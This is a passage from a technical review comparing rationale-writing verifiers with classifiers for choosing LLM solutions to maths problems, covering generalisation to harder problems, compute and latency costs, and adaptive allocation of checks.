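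Selection gets harder as lists get longer, even if the verifier's error rates stay the same, because fewer of the solver's answers are right. A solver that gets each letter right 70% of the time gets 24% of four-word lists right but only 12% of six-word lists, so a larger share of the answers the verifier accepts will be wrong.

Choosing answers with the classifier also did much better than taking a single sample, so a verifier can handle longer inputs without writing out its checks. The tests covered only the longer lists, so the rationale verifier's eight-point lead may have nothing to do with length and might be just as large on lists of two to four words.

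### From grade-school problems to competition maths

Zhang and colleagues tested their 9-billion-parameter Gemma verifiers, trained only on GSM8K, on 500 problems from MATH. Best-of-32 with the rationale verifier raised the share solved from 28% to 44.6% and also beat self-consistency. The rationale verifier did better than the classifier at every level of difficulty, and its lead was clearest in pre-algebra, algebra and precalculus. Both kinds of verifier improved as the Gemma model grew from 2 to 9 billion parameters, and the generative ones stayed ahead at each size.

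The rationale verifier matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with only five solutions, or 6.4 times fewer. Best-of-N curves flatten as $N$ grows, so a lead of a few points in accuracy can correspond to a several-fold difference in the number of solutions. The ratio also excludes the computation used for checking, since five solutions with 32 checks each require 160 written checks. With weighted self-consistency instead of best-of-N, the ratio fell to 2.5, so voting provides some of the same benefit.

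One of the MATH examples describes a line by $x = 8 + 2t$ and $y = -1 + 3t$ and asks for its equation in the form $y = mx + b$. The candidate solution correctly finds $t = (x-8)/2$ and substitutes this into the second equation, but then incorrectly simplifies $\frac{3}{2}(x-8) - 1$ to $\frac{3}{2}x - \frac{23}{2}$.

The rationale verifier rejects this step and gets $\frac{3}{2}x - 13$, which is correct because $\frac{3}{2}(x-8) - 1 = \frac{3}{2}x - 12 - 1$. The point at $t = 0$, $(8, -1)$, confirms this. At $x = 8$, the verifier's equation gives $12 - 13 = -1$, whereas the candidate's gives $12 - 11.5 = 0.5$.

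The classifier gave this wrong solution a score of 0.827. The rationale verifier's 32 checks averaged 0.438, so if most of them scored near 0 or 1, about 14 accepted the wrong equation. On the GSM8K cable bill problem, every check had rejected the wrong answer. The verifier could still find mistakes in harder algebra, but much less reliably.

### A lead of a few questions

The same GSM8K verifiers were also tested on four maths subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. The figures are percentages of questions answered correctly. The last column gives the rationale verifier's lead over the classifier as a share of the classifier's errors.

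| Subject | One sample | Classifier | Rationale verifier | Lead in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 80.1 | 90.6 | 91.1 | 0.5 | 5% |
| High-school maths | 52.2 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 1.3 | 5% |
| College maths | 47.6 | 53.0 | 56.1 | 3.1 | 7% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 3.5 | 7% |

Zhang and colleagues point out that the generative verifier's lead over the classifier grows with difficulty. The lead grows sevenfold in points, but mostly because the classifier makes more errors on the harder subjects. As a share of those errors, the lead hardly changes.

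The test sets are also small. The standard MMLU versions have 378 questions in elementary maths, 270 in high-school maths and 100 in each of the other two. If the researchers used these, every lead in the table is two to four questions. If two verifiers choose differently on 20 of 100 questions, and each is right on some of them, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is more than the lead in abstract algebra. All four leads favour the rationale verifier, which is mild evidence for a real advantage, but the table can't establish that the advantage grows with difficulty.

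The classifier achieved most of the rationale verifier's gain over a single sample: 95% in the two easier subjects, 64% in college maths and 78% in abstract algebra.

### Classifiers trained on easy problems

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) had already shown in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that a classifier can generalise in this way. They trained both solvers and verifiers on MATH problems from levels 1 to 3 and tested them on all five levels. They used the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a family of language models trained further on mathematical text. Their verifiers had a new head that output a number, and the best verifiers on their main dataset learned from both process and outcome labels.

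Weighting votes by the verifier's scores beat a plain majority vote, and the advantage was larger on levels 4 and 5 than on the levels used for training. The 34-billion-parameter system solved 52.5% of the 500 MATH problems using 1,024 solutions per problem. A plain vote over 256 solutions from solvers of the same size got 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on which solutions the solvers had been trained on. Best-of-N did worse than weighted voting, perhaps because the verifiers were fairly weak and the problems were difficult.

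The result was similar in programming. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on introductory problems from APPS, a set of coding exercises, and used it to choose among programs written by a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model. On 300 harder problems like those in job interviews, a single sampled program was fully correct for 10 problems, greedy decoding solved 18, and the classifier's pick from 16 samples solved 32. On 100 competition problems, a single sample solved none and the classifier's pick from 16 solved only three.

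The verifier's scores were less useful as a training reward. A 7-billion-parameter solver trained by reinforcement learning on easy problems, with rewards for right final answers, solved 42.0% of easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and 14.1% of hard ones (levels 4 and 5). Adding hard problems and rewards from a verifier trained on easy ones raised these figures to 45.4% and 14.9%, so most of the gain was on easy problems.

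Going from grade-school to competition maths is a longer jump than going from level 3 to level 4, so Zhang and colleagues describe their own generalisation as much stronger than this. But the two papers used different models, solvers and labels. A fairer comparison is with the classifier that Zhang's group trained, which also achieved a good part of the gain when going from grade-school to competition maths.

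### New subjects

The evidence on new subjects is mixed. ThinkPRM, trained only on maths, beat the classifier it was compared with on physics and programming, but that classifier had trained on far more maths. *GRAM*'s generative model beat its classifier only on unfamiliar preference data, and it did so without writing any rationale. Written checks can also fail to transfer. The verifier that Mahdavi and colleagues trained on proofs became much more precise on other proofs, but hardly more precise on problems with numerical answers.

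*Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared a discriminative model with a generative one on four datasets that differ increasingly from the training data. Both models are critics, which are used in reinforcement learning to judge progress partway through a solution. A critic reads an unfinished solution and predicts how likely a particular solver is to finish it correctly, so it isn't a best-of-N verifier. It should give even a flawless first half a low value if the solver usually fails later on.

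Both critics learned to predict how likely Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, was to solve maths problems from a set called DeepScaleR. The discriminative critic outputs a number in one pass. The generative critic writes an analysis and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. The researchers measured the true chance of success by having the solver finish each partial solution several times. The table shows each critic's mean squared error.

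| Test data | Distance from training data | Discriminative | Generative | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.0666 | 0.0531 | 20.3% |
| MATH, 500 problems | Mild | 0.1311 | 0.0796 | 39.3% |
| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.0524 | 0.0249 | 52.5% |
| GPQA | High | 0.0583 | 0.0300 | 48.5% |

The generative critic's advantage is larger on all three unfamiliar datasets than on the familiar one, though it is slightly smaller on GPQA, the most distant, than on the next most distant. Measured as a plain difference in error, the advantage is largest on MATH, which Shan and colleagues class as a mild shift. The size of the errors also depends on the solver. If the solver fails almost every AIME problem, a critic can get a low error there by always predicting a value near zero.

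The generative critic's prompt also gives the solver's size and average success rate, which the discriminative critic would have to learn from its training data. Without these hints, the generative critic's error rose from 0.051 to 0.058 in a separate test, so the hints account for a noticeable part of its lead.

A ranking test is closer to what a verifier does. Shan and colleagues sampled several possible next passages for a partial solution and had each critic pick the one that gave the solver the best chance of success. With eight candidates, the generative critic picked the best one 33.2% of the time and the discriminative critic 20.4%, compared with 12.5% for a random pick.

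They also trained each critic ten times with different random seeds. The discriminative critics' errors varied widely between seeds and didn't fall reliably as the model grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The generative critics varied less and improved with size. Discriminative verifiers did improve with size in the Gemma experiments on MATH, so they may fail to improve only when predicting future success. But if verifiers vary as much between seeds as these critics did, a lead of three or four MMLU questions could reverse in another training run.

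### Stronger solvers

In the maths experiments on GSM8K and MMLU, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote both the training and test solutions, so the experiments don't show how well a verifier judges solutions from a stronger model. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, studied this directly, though with LLM judges instead of trained verifiers. They had 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o, each judge solutions from all 15 models, including their own. Each judge wrote out a check and then gave a verdict. The problems included 2,347 from maths tests.

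A stronger solver's mistakes tend to be on harder problems, which could make them look subtler than they are. To prevent this, the researchers included only problems that every solver got wrong at least once when they measured how often judges caught mistakes.

On these problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges likewise rejected a smaller share of wrong solutions from stronger solvers. They accepted most correct solutions from any solver, and slightly more from stronger ones.

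After such a fall, the verdict gives very little information. As in the formula for best-of-N, acceptance multiplies the odds that a solution is right by $t/f$, where $t$ and $f$ are now the shares of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. If $t$ is 0.95 for both solvers, acceptance triples the odds for a solution from Llama ($0.95/0.32$) but raises them by only about 14% for one from Qwen3-32B ($0.95/0.83$).

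Two other effects may add to the fall. The judge in this example comes from the same family as the stronger solver, so the two may share blind spots. Any mistakes in the reference answers would also matter, because a strong solver would often give the true answer and the test would count the judge as wrong for accepting it. Neither effect is likely to explain such a large fall, especially since the fall also occurred with judges from other families.

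Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of mistakes that solvers make. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check the wrong solutions for surface errors such as self-contradictions, arithmetic slips and missing final answers. The stronger the solver, the fewer of its wrong solutions contained such errors. A strong solver might overlook a case at the start and then reason consistently to a wrong answer, leaving no contradiction for the judge to notice.

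A judge can therefore help a weak solver more than a strong one. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 points more accurate than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the gap was 2.5 points. With strong solvers, filtering added at most about ten points, and GPT-4o was hardly more useful than Qwen2.5-7B. Judges that reason at length did better, but they too caught fewer mistakes from stronger solvers.

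Iyengar later found the same rise in accepted mistakes, but attributed it partly to badly set thresholds. A trained verifier that ranks solutions might therefore avoid part of the loss that Zhou and colleagues measured. The more capable 2026 judges in *AdvancedMathBench* still accepted many wrong proofs, though the test set was deliberately hard.

Evidence about trained verifiers is limited. Sun and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter classifier improved the results of a 34-billion-parameter solver. However, the classifier's step labels came from PRM800K, whose solutions were written by a version of GPT-4, so it had already learned from a stronger model's mistakes.

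### What carries over to harder problems

One explanation for the results on harder problems is that written checking follows a procedure, in which the verifier reworks each step of a solution and compares the results. The same procedure can apply when problems involve square roots instead of whole numbers, whereas the cues a classifier uses to recognize a good solution may stop working.

Another MATH example seems to show the procedure at work. The problem is to simplify

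$$\frac{\sqrt{2.5^2-0.7^2}}{2.7-2.5}.$$

The candidate solution treats the square root as $2.5 - 0.7$ and gets the wrong answer, 9. The classifier gave this solution a score of 0.9993. The rationale verifier copied each step and wrote its own "Expected Answer" beside it, as it did on GSM8K. It calculated the square root correctly as $\sqrt{5.76} = 2.4$ and got the right answer, 12.

The layout came from training on GSM8K, but the knowledge of square roots must have come mostly from pre-training. A problem can be harder than those in the fine-tuning set without being harder than anything the model has read. The Llemma solvers show how much a base model may already know. With greedy decoding, a 34-billion-parameter solver fine-tuned only on MATH levels 1 to 3 got 24.8% of the test problems right, compared with 25.6% for one fine-tuned on all five levels. When the solvers were trained on better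 solutions, they got 32.2% and 35.4% right.

The rationale verifier and the classifier started from the same Gemma model, so prior knowledge alone can't explain the rationale verifier's lead. But writing may make that knowledge easier to use. Shan and colleagues provide a formal basis for the argument about a limited number of layers. A transformer (the type of network behind these models) with a fixed number of layers probably can't do some tasks of predicting success in one pass, however large it is. With enough written steps, it can compute anything that an ordinary program can compute in a reasonable time. These are worst-case results for inputs of unlimited length, so they don't show that any particular MATH solution can't be checked in a single pass, but they are consistent with ThinkPRM's larger lead on harder problems.

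The trained Gemma verifier chose MATH solutions better than the Gemini judge did, although Gemini was a more capable model and also wrote checks. This is some evidence that training on GSM8K taught Gemma something useful for MATH. But it may have been something quite basic, such as how to give a readable verdict, which accounted for much of ThinkPRM's gain over an untrained judge.

The verifier might also simply solve the problem again and compare answers. Let $q(a)$ be the chance that its own solution ends in answer $a$, and suppose it says "Yes" exactly when its answer matches the candidate's. Averaged over many checks, a solution with answer $a$ then scores $q(a)$, and best-of-N picks

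$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} q(a)$$

where $A$ is the set of answers that the solver proposed. This is the verifier's own majority vote, restricted to the solver's answers. The solver's reasoning would play no part, and the verifier would be little help on problems it couldn't solve itself.

LLM judges sometimes check a solution by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. Zhou and colleagues found that judges accept fewer right solutions as problems get harder. On the hardest problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections contained a mistake in its own working. On hard reasoning problems with few possible answers, some judges did worse than chance, as comparing answers would predict. If there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, it rejects every right solution and, if wrong answers are evenly split, accepts half of the wrong ones. Its accuracy, averaged over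 right and wrong solutions, is then 25%, compared with 50% for random verdicts.

But a model's skill at solving problems doesn't fully determine how well it judges solutions. On one group of hard maths problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged solutions with about 70% accuracy. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about ten percentage points.

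The examples from the trained Gemma verifier fall between checking and solving. For the equation of the line, it accepted the candidate's substitution and redid only the arithmetic, which is easier than solving the problem from the start. In another example, a solution claims that $\sqrt{53} = \sqrt{49+4} = \sqrt{49} + \sqrt{4} = 9$. The verifier rejected it but marked the first step as the mistake, although 53 does equal 49 + 4. It also called $\sqrt{53}$, rather than 53, a prime number. It apparently recognised that $\sqrt{53}$ can't be simplified and rejected any step leading to a different answer, without identifying the false one.

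Comparing the verifier's choices with its own majority vote over the same answers would show how much the candidate's reasoning contributes. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison or how well their GSM8K-trained verifiers themselves solve MATH problems.

If the verifier mostly redoes individual steps, its success on harder problems may not carry over to stronger solvers. Redoing a step catches algebra mistakes but doesn't check the plan behind it. In the problem about John and Jim's ages, the verifier approved a nonsensical equation and rejected the solution only after working out Jim's age separately. Stronger solvers make fewer calculation mistakes, so a larger share of their wrong solutions have correct calculations but a faulty plan. To reject those, a verifier has to check the plan or solve the problem itself, and its own solutions to hard problems are often wrong.

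## Comparing verifiers at equal compute

A comparison that counts only solutions leaves out the compute used to check them. Zhang and colleagues' rationale verifier matched the classifier on MATH with five solutions instead of 32, but it also generated 32 checks of each solution. If a check is as long as a solution, the rationale verifier's result took as much compute as generating 165 solutions, compared with about 32 for the classifier's.

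### What a check costs

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a formula for this. A model with $P$ parameters performs about $2P$ arithmetic operations (FLOPs) for each token it writes. If the same model solves and verifies, and a check is $\ell$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost

$$C(S,V) = S(1+\ell V)$$

where one unit is the cost of writing one solution. (They write $\lambda$ for $\ell$. Their $S$ and $V$ are the $N$ and $K$ of earlier sections.) Self-consistency needs no checks, so it costs $S$. In the MATH example, $5 \times (1+32) = 165$.

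The formula counts only the tokens that a model writes, and so flatters the classifier, which writes nothing but still has to read. Montgomery and colleagues use a fuller count. For a model with $L$ layers, hidden representations of length $d$ and inner layers of width $m$, its main terms simplify to

$$F \approx L\left[(8d^2+4dm)\,T + 2d\,T^2\right]$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens read and written together. Reading a token therefore takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. A classifier as large as the solver, reading every solution in full, would raise the cost of ranking 32 solutions from 32 units to about 64. That is still far below 165, but a classifier is only really cheap in FLOPs if it is small or reads a shortened solution. In time it is cheap at any size, because a model reads all the tokens of a text in parallel and writes them one by one.

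The figure of 165 also holds only if the solver and verifier are the same size. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model checked solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is presumably larger, so the true ratio was probably lower.

### Written checks against more votes

Singhi and colleagues used the formula to compare two uses of a fixed amount of compute: writing checks, or generating more solutions and taking a vote. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 MATH problems. A copy of the same model, fine-tuned on rationales from GPT-4o, checked each solution up to 32 times. The training method was similar to the one Zhang and colleagues used for GSM8K. Singhi and colleagues set $\ell = 2$ because they allowed 2,048 tokens for a check and 1,024 for a solution, so the compute figures are based on these limits, not on measured lengths.

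With 32 checks per solution, the verifier matched self-consistency using a quarter of the solutions. At equal compute the order reversed. Written checking needed 8 times the compute to match self-consistency, and 128 times to beat its best result by 3.8%. The pattern held for other models and tests:

| Solver and verifier | Test | Compute to match voting | Largest gain | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
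| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on MATH | AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | GPQA | not given | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The very large multiples are partly due to the experiment's design. On MATH, self-consistency with the Llama model levelled off at about 128 solutions, which use 128 units of compute. The largest setting that Singhi and colleagues ran, 256 solutions with 32 checks each, uses $256 \times 65 = 16{,}640$ units, or 130 times as much. The 3.8% gain apparently comes from that setting, and a smaller one may have achieved most of it.

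Written checking helped most on hard problems. On the hardest level of MATH, it improved on self-consistency by up to 30% in relative terms. The near-doubling on AIME 2024 may amount to only a handful of problems, because the test has 30 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama presumably solves few of them. For QwQ-32B, the only model here that reasons at length before answering, the gain of 2.5% on the same test is less than one problem.

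Singhi and colleagues put their verifier at a disadvantage by using plain best-of-N. Weighted self-consistency would have let it use the votes too, which might have lowered the break-even point. A verifier with more reliable checks would also need fewer of them. The fine-tuned Llama verifier matched the accuracy of a prompted one with up to 16 times less compute, though most of the good results still took at least 32 checks per solution.

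Singhi and colleagues didn't test a classifier, so their results show when written checks beat voting but not when they beat a cheaper verifier.

### Splitting a budget between solutions and checks

Once the budget is large enough for written checks, it has to cover both solutions and checks. Singhi and colleagues measured accuracy for many combinations, found the best one at each budget, and fitted power laws to the results. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama on MATH,

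$$S \propto C^{0.57}, \qquad V \propto C^{0.39}$$

With ten times the compute, the number of solutions should then grow about 3.7 times ($10^{0.57}$) and the number of checks per solution about 2.5 times ($10^{0.39}$). Starting from 8 solutions with 4 checks each, this gives about 30 solutions with 10 checks each. The exponents were 0.75 for solutions and 0.32 for checks with Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 with Llama-3.3-70B. In all three cases, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution. This makes sense because extra checks only reduce the random error in a verdict, while extra solutions can include a right answer that was missing.

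Iyengar tested whether the first pair of exponents carries over to other settings, starting from one check per solution at the smallest budget. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote the solutions, one of eight LLM judges picked at random made each check, and a check used as much compute as a solution. The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost compared with the best split in hindsight.

| Rule | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA |
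|---|---|---|
| Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always one check per solution | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks per solution | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Split planned from a labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The exponents did well on MATH, and on GPQA they beat both cruder rules but not the plan. The pilot used half the problems, with 32 labelled solutions to each, and Iyengar scored every rule on the other half. The results differ between the two test sets because extra checks help more on GPQA. With 64 solutions, going from one check each to nine added 4.8 points on GPQA but almost nothing on MATH, because many of the wrong answers on MATH are accepted by most of the judges.

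Iyengar also reports a loss of about 12 points for the same rule on another set of MATH samples, but that is weak evidence about the exponents because the adapted rule always used the strongest solver, and the smallest budgets didn't cover even one solution from it.

### A small classifier against Heimdall

In October 2025, Montgomery and colleagues added the missing comparison of discriminative and generative verifiers at equal compute. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to generate solutions to AIME 2025 problems, then scored the solutions with either their own 1.5-billion-parameter classifier or Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter rationale verifier that Shi and Jin trained by reinforcement learning.

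Writing 32 solutions to a problem took $2.0\times10^{16}$ FLOPs on average. Scoring them with the classifier took $4.1\times10^{14}$ FLOPs, or 2% as much. Checking each solution once with Heimdall took $3.1\times10^{16}$ FLOPs, or about 1.55 times as much as writing them. This ratio is $\ell$ in Singhi and colleagues' formula.

On its own, the classifier did worse than a plain vote (60.8% against 66.6% with 32 solutions), but combining its scores with the votes through the pessimistic rule raised this to 69.1%. Montgomery and colleagues applied the same rule to Heimdall's verdicts, so both verifiers were combined with the votes.

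With one Heimdall check per solution, the classifier did better at every budget tested, up to 128 solutions. Heimdall did best with two checks per solution, but even then it beat the classifier only above about $2.2\times10^{16}$ FLOPs. By the compute figures above, that budget allows about 34 solutions with the classifier, or eight or nine with two Heimdall checks each. At $5\times10^{15}$ FLOPs, where the classifier led by 6.1 points, it could choose among about eight solutions while Heimdall would have about two, too few for even a perfect verifier to help much.

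Heimdall does better than the classifier at much larger budgets. Shi and Jin report that it reached 83.3% on AIME 2025, far above anything the classifier achieved, but this took 256 solutions and 64 checks of each. If those checks were as long as the ones Montgomery and colleagues measured, Heimdall used about 800 times the compute of 32 solutions.

#### Latency

The difference is larger still in waiting time. These are average seconds per AIME 2025 problem on one H100 GPU:

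| Solutions | Writing them | Scoring with the classifier | Two Heimdall checks of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 0.05 | 552 |
| 4 | 288 | 0.21 | 657 |
| 16 | 783 | 0.83 | 1,826 |
| 32 | 1,434 | 1.66 | 3,424 |
| 128 | 5,514 | 6.65 | 13,161 |

The classifier adds about 0.1% to the solving time. By this measure it came out ahead for any wait shorter than 22.5 minutes.

Montgomery and colleagues' headline figure is the classifier's 15.3-point lead over Heimdall at a wait of 13.8 minutes. According to the table, that is just long enough to write one solution and have Heimdall check it twice, so Heimdall has nothing to choose from. In the same time, the classifier can rank 16 solutions. The lead therefore apparently measures the benefit of having 16 solutions instead of one, and would be much the same with any verifier in Heimdall's place. At 15.7 minutes, about enough time to write four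 solutions and have Heimdall check each twice, the lead was 2.8 points.

These times also apply only to a single GPU. Running checks of different solutions in parallel on several GPUs shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

#### What else differed between the two verifiers

This comparison is between a small classifier that writes nothing and Heimdall, which has about 20 times as many parameters and writes long checks. A 1.5-billion-parameter rationale verifier that wrote checks as long as Heimdall's would add only about 7% to the compute used for solving. Khalifa and colleagues trained a verifier of that size, but nobody has included one in this comparison. A 32-billion-parameter classifier would probably choose better than the small one, but it would use perhaps 40% as much compute as solving does.

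Heimdall was also trained on solutions from the same model that served as the solver here, while the classifier was trained in one pass over solutions from ten models. Any of these differences could change the threshold.

The direct comparison used one solver and the 30 problems of one year's AIME. Montgomery and colleagues report margins of error of about half a point, but they calculated these by redrawing solutions from a fixed pool for the same problems, so the margins don't account for which problems happened to be on the test. The classifier's gain over self-consistency, 2.5 points, is less than one problem out of 30. The gain is more believable because the combination also beat self-consistency on AIME 2024, GPQA and a third set of maths problems, and with solvers of four sizes from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The threshold of $2.2\times10^{16}$ lacks this support from other problem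 sets and solvers.

A second comparison covers more problems but doesn't equalise compute. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) tested many ready-made verifiers on answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The verifiers had 8 to 72 billion parameters and included both LLM judges and reward models, which output a score. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Way of choosing | MATH, 500 problems | GPQA | MMLU Pro |
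|---|---|---|---|
| First sample | 78.0 | 42.9 | 69.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 74.4 |
| Best reward model, one score | 94.4 | 58.4 | 81.8 |
| Best judge, one score | 90.2 | 61.1 | 79.5 |
| Best judge, five scores from five prompts | 88.1 | 57.2 | 80.8 |
| Five best judges together | 93.4 | 65.2 | 85.4 |

The best reward model beat the best judge on two of the three tests, though both may have been chosen using these same problems, which would inflate both results. Asking one judge five times, with a different prompt each time, lowered accuracy on MATH and GPQA. Asking five different judges once each, which takes the same number of calls, raised accuracy on all three tests. Five different reward models also beat five scores from one reward model by 2 to 9 points.

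The ranking of verifiers can change with the subject. Iyengar picked the answer with the highest combined score from this project's verifiers and got 86–93% on MATH, compared with about 81% for answers chosen by judges. On GPQA, the same method got about 43%, which was lower than the result from a single call to a judge.

### Shorter checks

A verifier that writes out its checks can save compute by writing less. In *Solve-Detect-Verify*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2025) first tried making a reasoning model skip its reasoning and give only a brief check. This used 27 to 40 times fewer tokens, but only 39–56% of the errors the model reported in maths solutions were real.

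They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning to write short checks, rewarding it for locating the first error and penalizing unsuitable length. The checks were meant to be brief for correct solutions and to explain somewhat more for wrong ones. Their verifier, FlexiVe, starts with $k$ short checks. If enough agree, it accepts their verdict; otherwise, it writes $k/8$ long checks (at least one) and uses those.

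Suppose FlexiVe runs $k=8$ short checks per solution, each using a thirtieth of the compute of a long check, and the short checks disagree on 30% of solutions. The average compute per solution is then $8/30 + 0.3$, or 0.57 of a long check. On the MATH part of ProcessBench, FlexiVe with $k=8$ located errors more accurately than the baseline while writing about a third as many tokens. Its weakness is that when all the short checks make the same mistake, they agree, so FlexiVe never writes a long one.

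Longer checks aren't always more accurate, even on hard material. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on 200 gradings at two levels of effort. Raising its reasoning from about 2,400 tokens to 10,400 left its agreement with the reference verdicts at 84.0% and raised the bill from \$7.07 to \$28.61. Ten verdicts changed, but the gains and losses cancelled out. For GPT-OSS-120B, more effort raised agreement from 72% to 84% on another sample. The right length for a check evidently has to be measured for each model.

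Outside maths, *ThinknCheck* (2026) sorted the rationales of a 1-billion-parameter fact checker by length and found the highest accuracy for those of medium length. When its rationales were shortest, the checker tended to approve a claim because it shared words with the source, and when they were longest, it was too cautious. But harder claims also produce longer rationales, so shortening them wouldn't necessarily help.

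### A classifier that picks what to check

A verifier that needs little compute can also screen solutions for one that needs more. Suppose a classifier ranks 32 solutions and a rationale verifier checks only the top four, eight times each. With $\ell = 1.5$, this takes $32 + 4\times8\times1.5 = 80$ units of compute, plus a little for the classifier. Checking all 32 solutions eight times would take 416 units.

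Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best version of this idea. Writing and scoring a solution costs $c_{\text{rew}}$, and a full check costs $c_{\text{ver}}$. The search ends when a solution passes a full check. If $h(r)$ is the chance that a solution with score $r$ passes, the cheapest policy checks a solution exactly when $h(r)$ is above a threshold $\tau$ that satisfies

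$$c_{\text{ver}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(h(r)-\tau,\,0)\big] = \tau\, c_{\text{rew}}$$

and its expected total cost is $c_{\text{ver}}/\tau$.

For example, suppose 20% of solutions score high and half of these are right, while only 5% of the rest are right. If a check takes ten times as much compute as a solution, $\tau$ is 1/3, so only the high scorers are worth checking. Finding a right solution then takes, on average, the compute needed to generate 30 solutions, compared with 79 when checking every solution. If a check takes 1.5 times as much compute as a solution, which is closer to Heimdall's ratio, the figures are 13 and 18. If a check takes a tenth as much compute as a solution, $\tau$ falls to about 0.01 and it is best to check everything. A shortlist therefore saves the most when the full check takes much more compute than solving.

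In practice nobody knows $h$ in advance. Dughmi and colleagues' algorithm, ADAP, starts with a few solutions and a few checks of the top-ranked ones, then roughly doubles the effort until a solution passes. It assumes only that a higher-scored solution is at least as likely to pass as a lower-scored one. They prove that its expected compute is at most 154 times that of the best policy, though this bound is loose. No such guarantee is possible without some assumption linking scores to correctness.

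A test of ADAP used 27 competition maths problems and 83 programming problems, and counted each check as ten times the compute of a solution. Among fixed policies that always found a correct solution, the one using the least compute needed 2.9 times as much as ADAP on maths and 5.5 times as much on programming. A fixed policy with ADAP's average compute budget succeeded in 74.4% of maths trials and 88.0% of programming trials.

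The full checks used by Dughmi and colleagues compared the answer with the known one or ran hidden tests, so they practically never accepted a wrong solution. A rationale verifier sometimes does, and a shortlist makes this worse because it contains only the wrong solutions that a classifier has already rated highly. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) makes the general point that selection changes the mix of solutions a verifier has to check, so what matters is its accuracy on that mix. Dughmi and colleagues didn't try ADAP with a rationale verifier.

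Selective checking can also reduce verifier calls within a solution. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure* (2026) describes a search that chooses which intermediate steps to send to the verifier. On the 500 MATH problems, checking every step took 64 verifier calls and solved 45.0%, while checking only selected steps took 54 calls and solved 51.8%.

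### Matching effort to difficulty

An easy problem needs one solution and a hard one may need hundreds, so giving every problem the same budget wastes some of it. The usual remedy is to spend more on harder problems, but that is only right up to a point. If the solver is right with probability $p$ and has already made $n$ attempts, one more attempt raises the chance of having a right solution by

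$$p(1-p)^n$$

For a given $n$, the gain from another attempt is largest at $p = 1/(n+1)$. After 16 attempts, another one adds 2.2 percentage points if $p$ is 6%, 0.1 points if $p$ is 0.1%, and almost nothing if $p$ is 50%. It is therefore best to make the most attempts on fairly hard problems and to give up on hopeless ones.

*Give Up to Get More* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and also tests ways to estimate each problem's difficulty. When the same problems recurred and stored success rates were available, a simple rule captured 50–100% of the gain from a perfect allocation. On new problems, low-compute estimates of difficulty (from the text, an LLM's rating or a smaller model's attempts) gained at most 1.7 points at 16 attempts per problem.

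Reacting to results is more promising than predicting them. ADAP used about as much compute as a policy that was given the solver's success rate on every problem and sorted the problems into five classes of difficulty. But ADAP keeps trying until it solves a problem, and the evaluation excluded every problem that the solver never got right. Iyengar tested a version with a compute limit on programming contest problems, using the public tests as the verifier. Stopping at the first program that passed used 5–25% less of the budget with about the same success rate, and using the leftover compute on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points.

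A system can also verify only some of its answers. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), Qwen3-4B wrote one solution per problem, and a small classifier decided which solutions the model should check and revise. This is revision, not best-of-N, but the token accounting is useful here. The figures are for the 500 MATH problems, with the average number of tokens per problem.

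| Policy | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One solution, limit of 4,096 tokens | 59.0 | 4,313 |
| Check every solution | 75.5 | 8,125 |
| Check about half, chosen by the classifier | 76.3 | 7,104 |
| One solution, limit of 8,192 tokens, no check | 76.0 | 5,124 |

Selective checking used less compute than checking every answer and was at least as accurate. But allowing a longer first attempt did as well with 28% fewer tokens, because many of the original solutions had been cut off at the length limit. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, checking every answer lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 72.3% because the model changed correct answers to wrong ones.

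### When each choice pays

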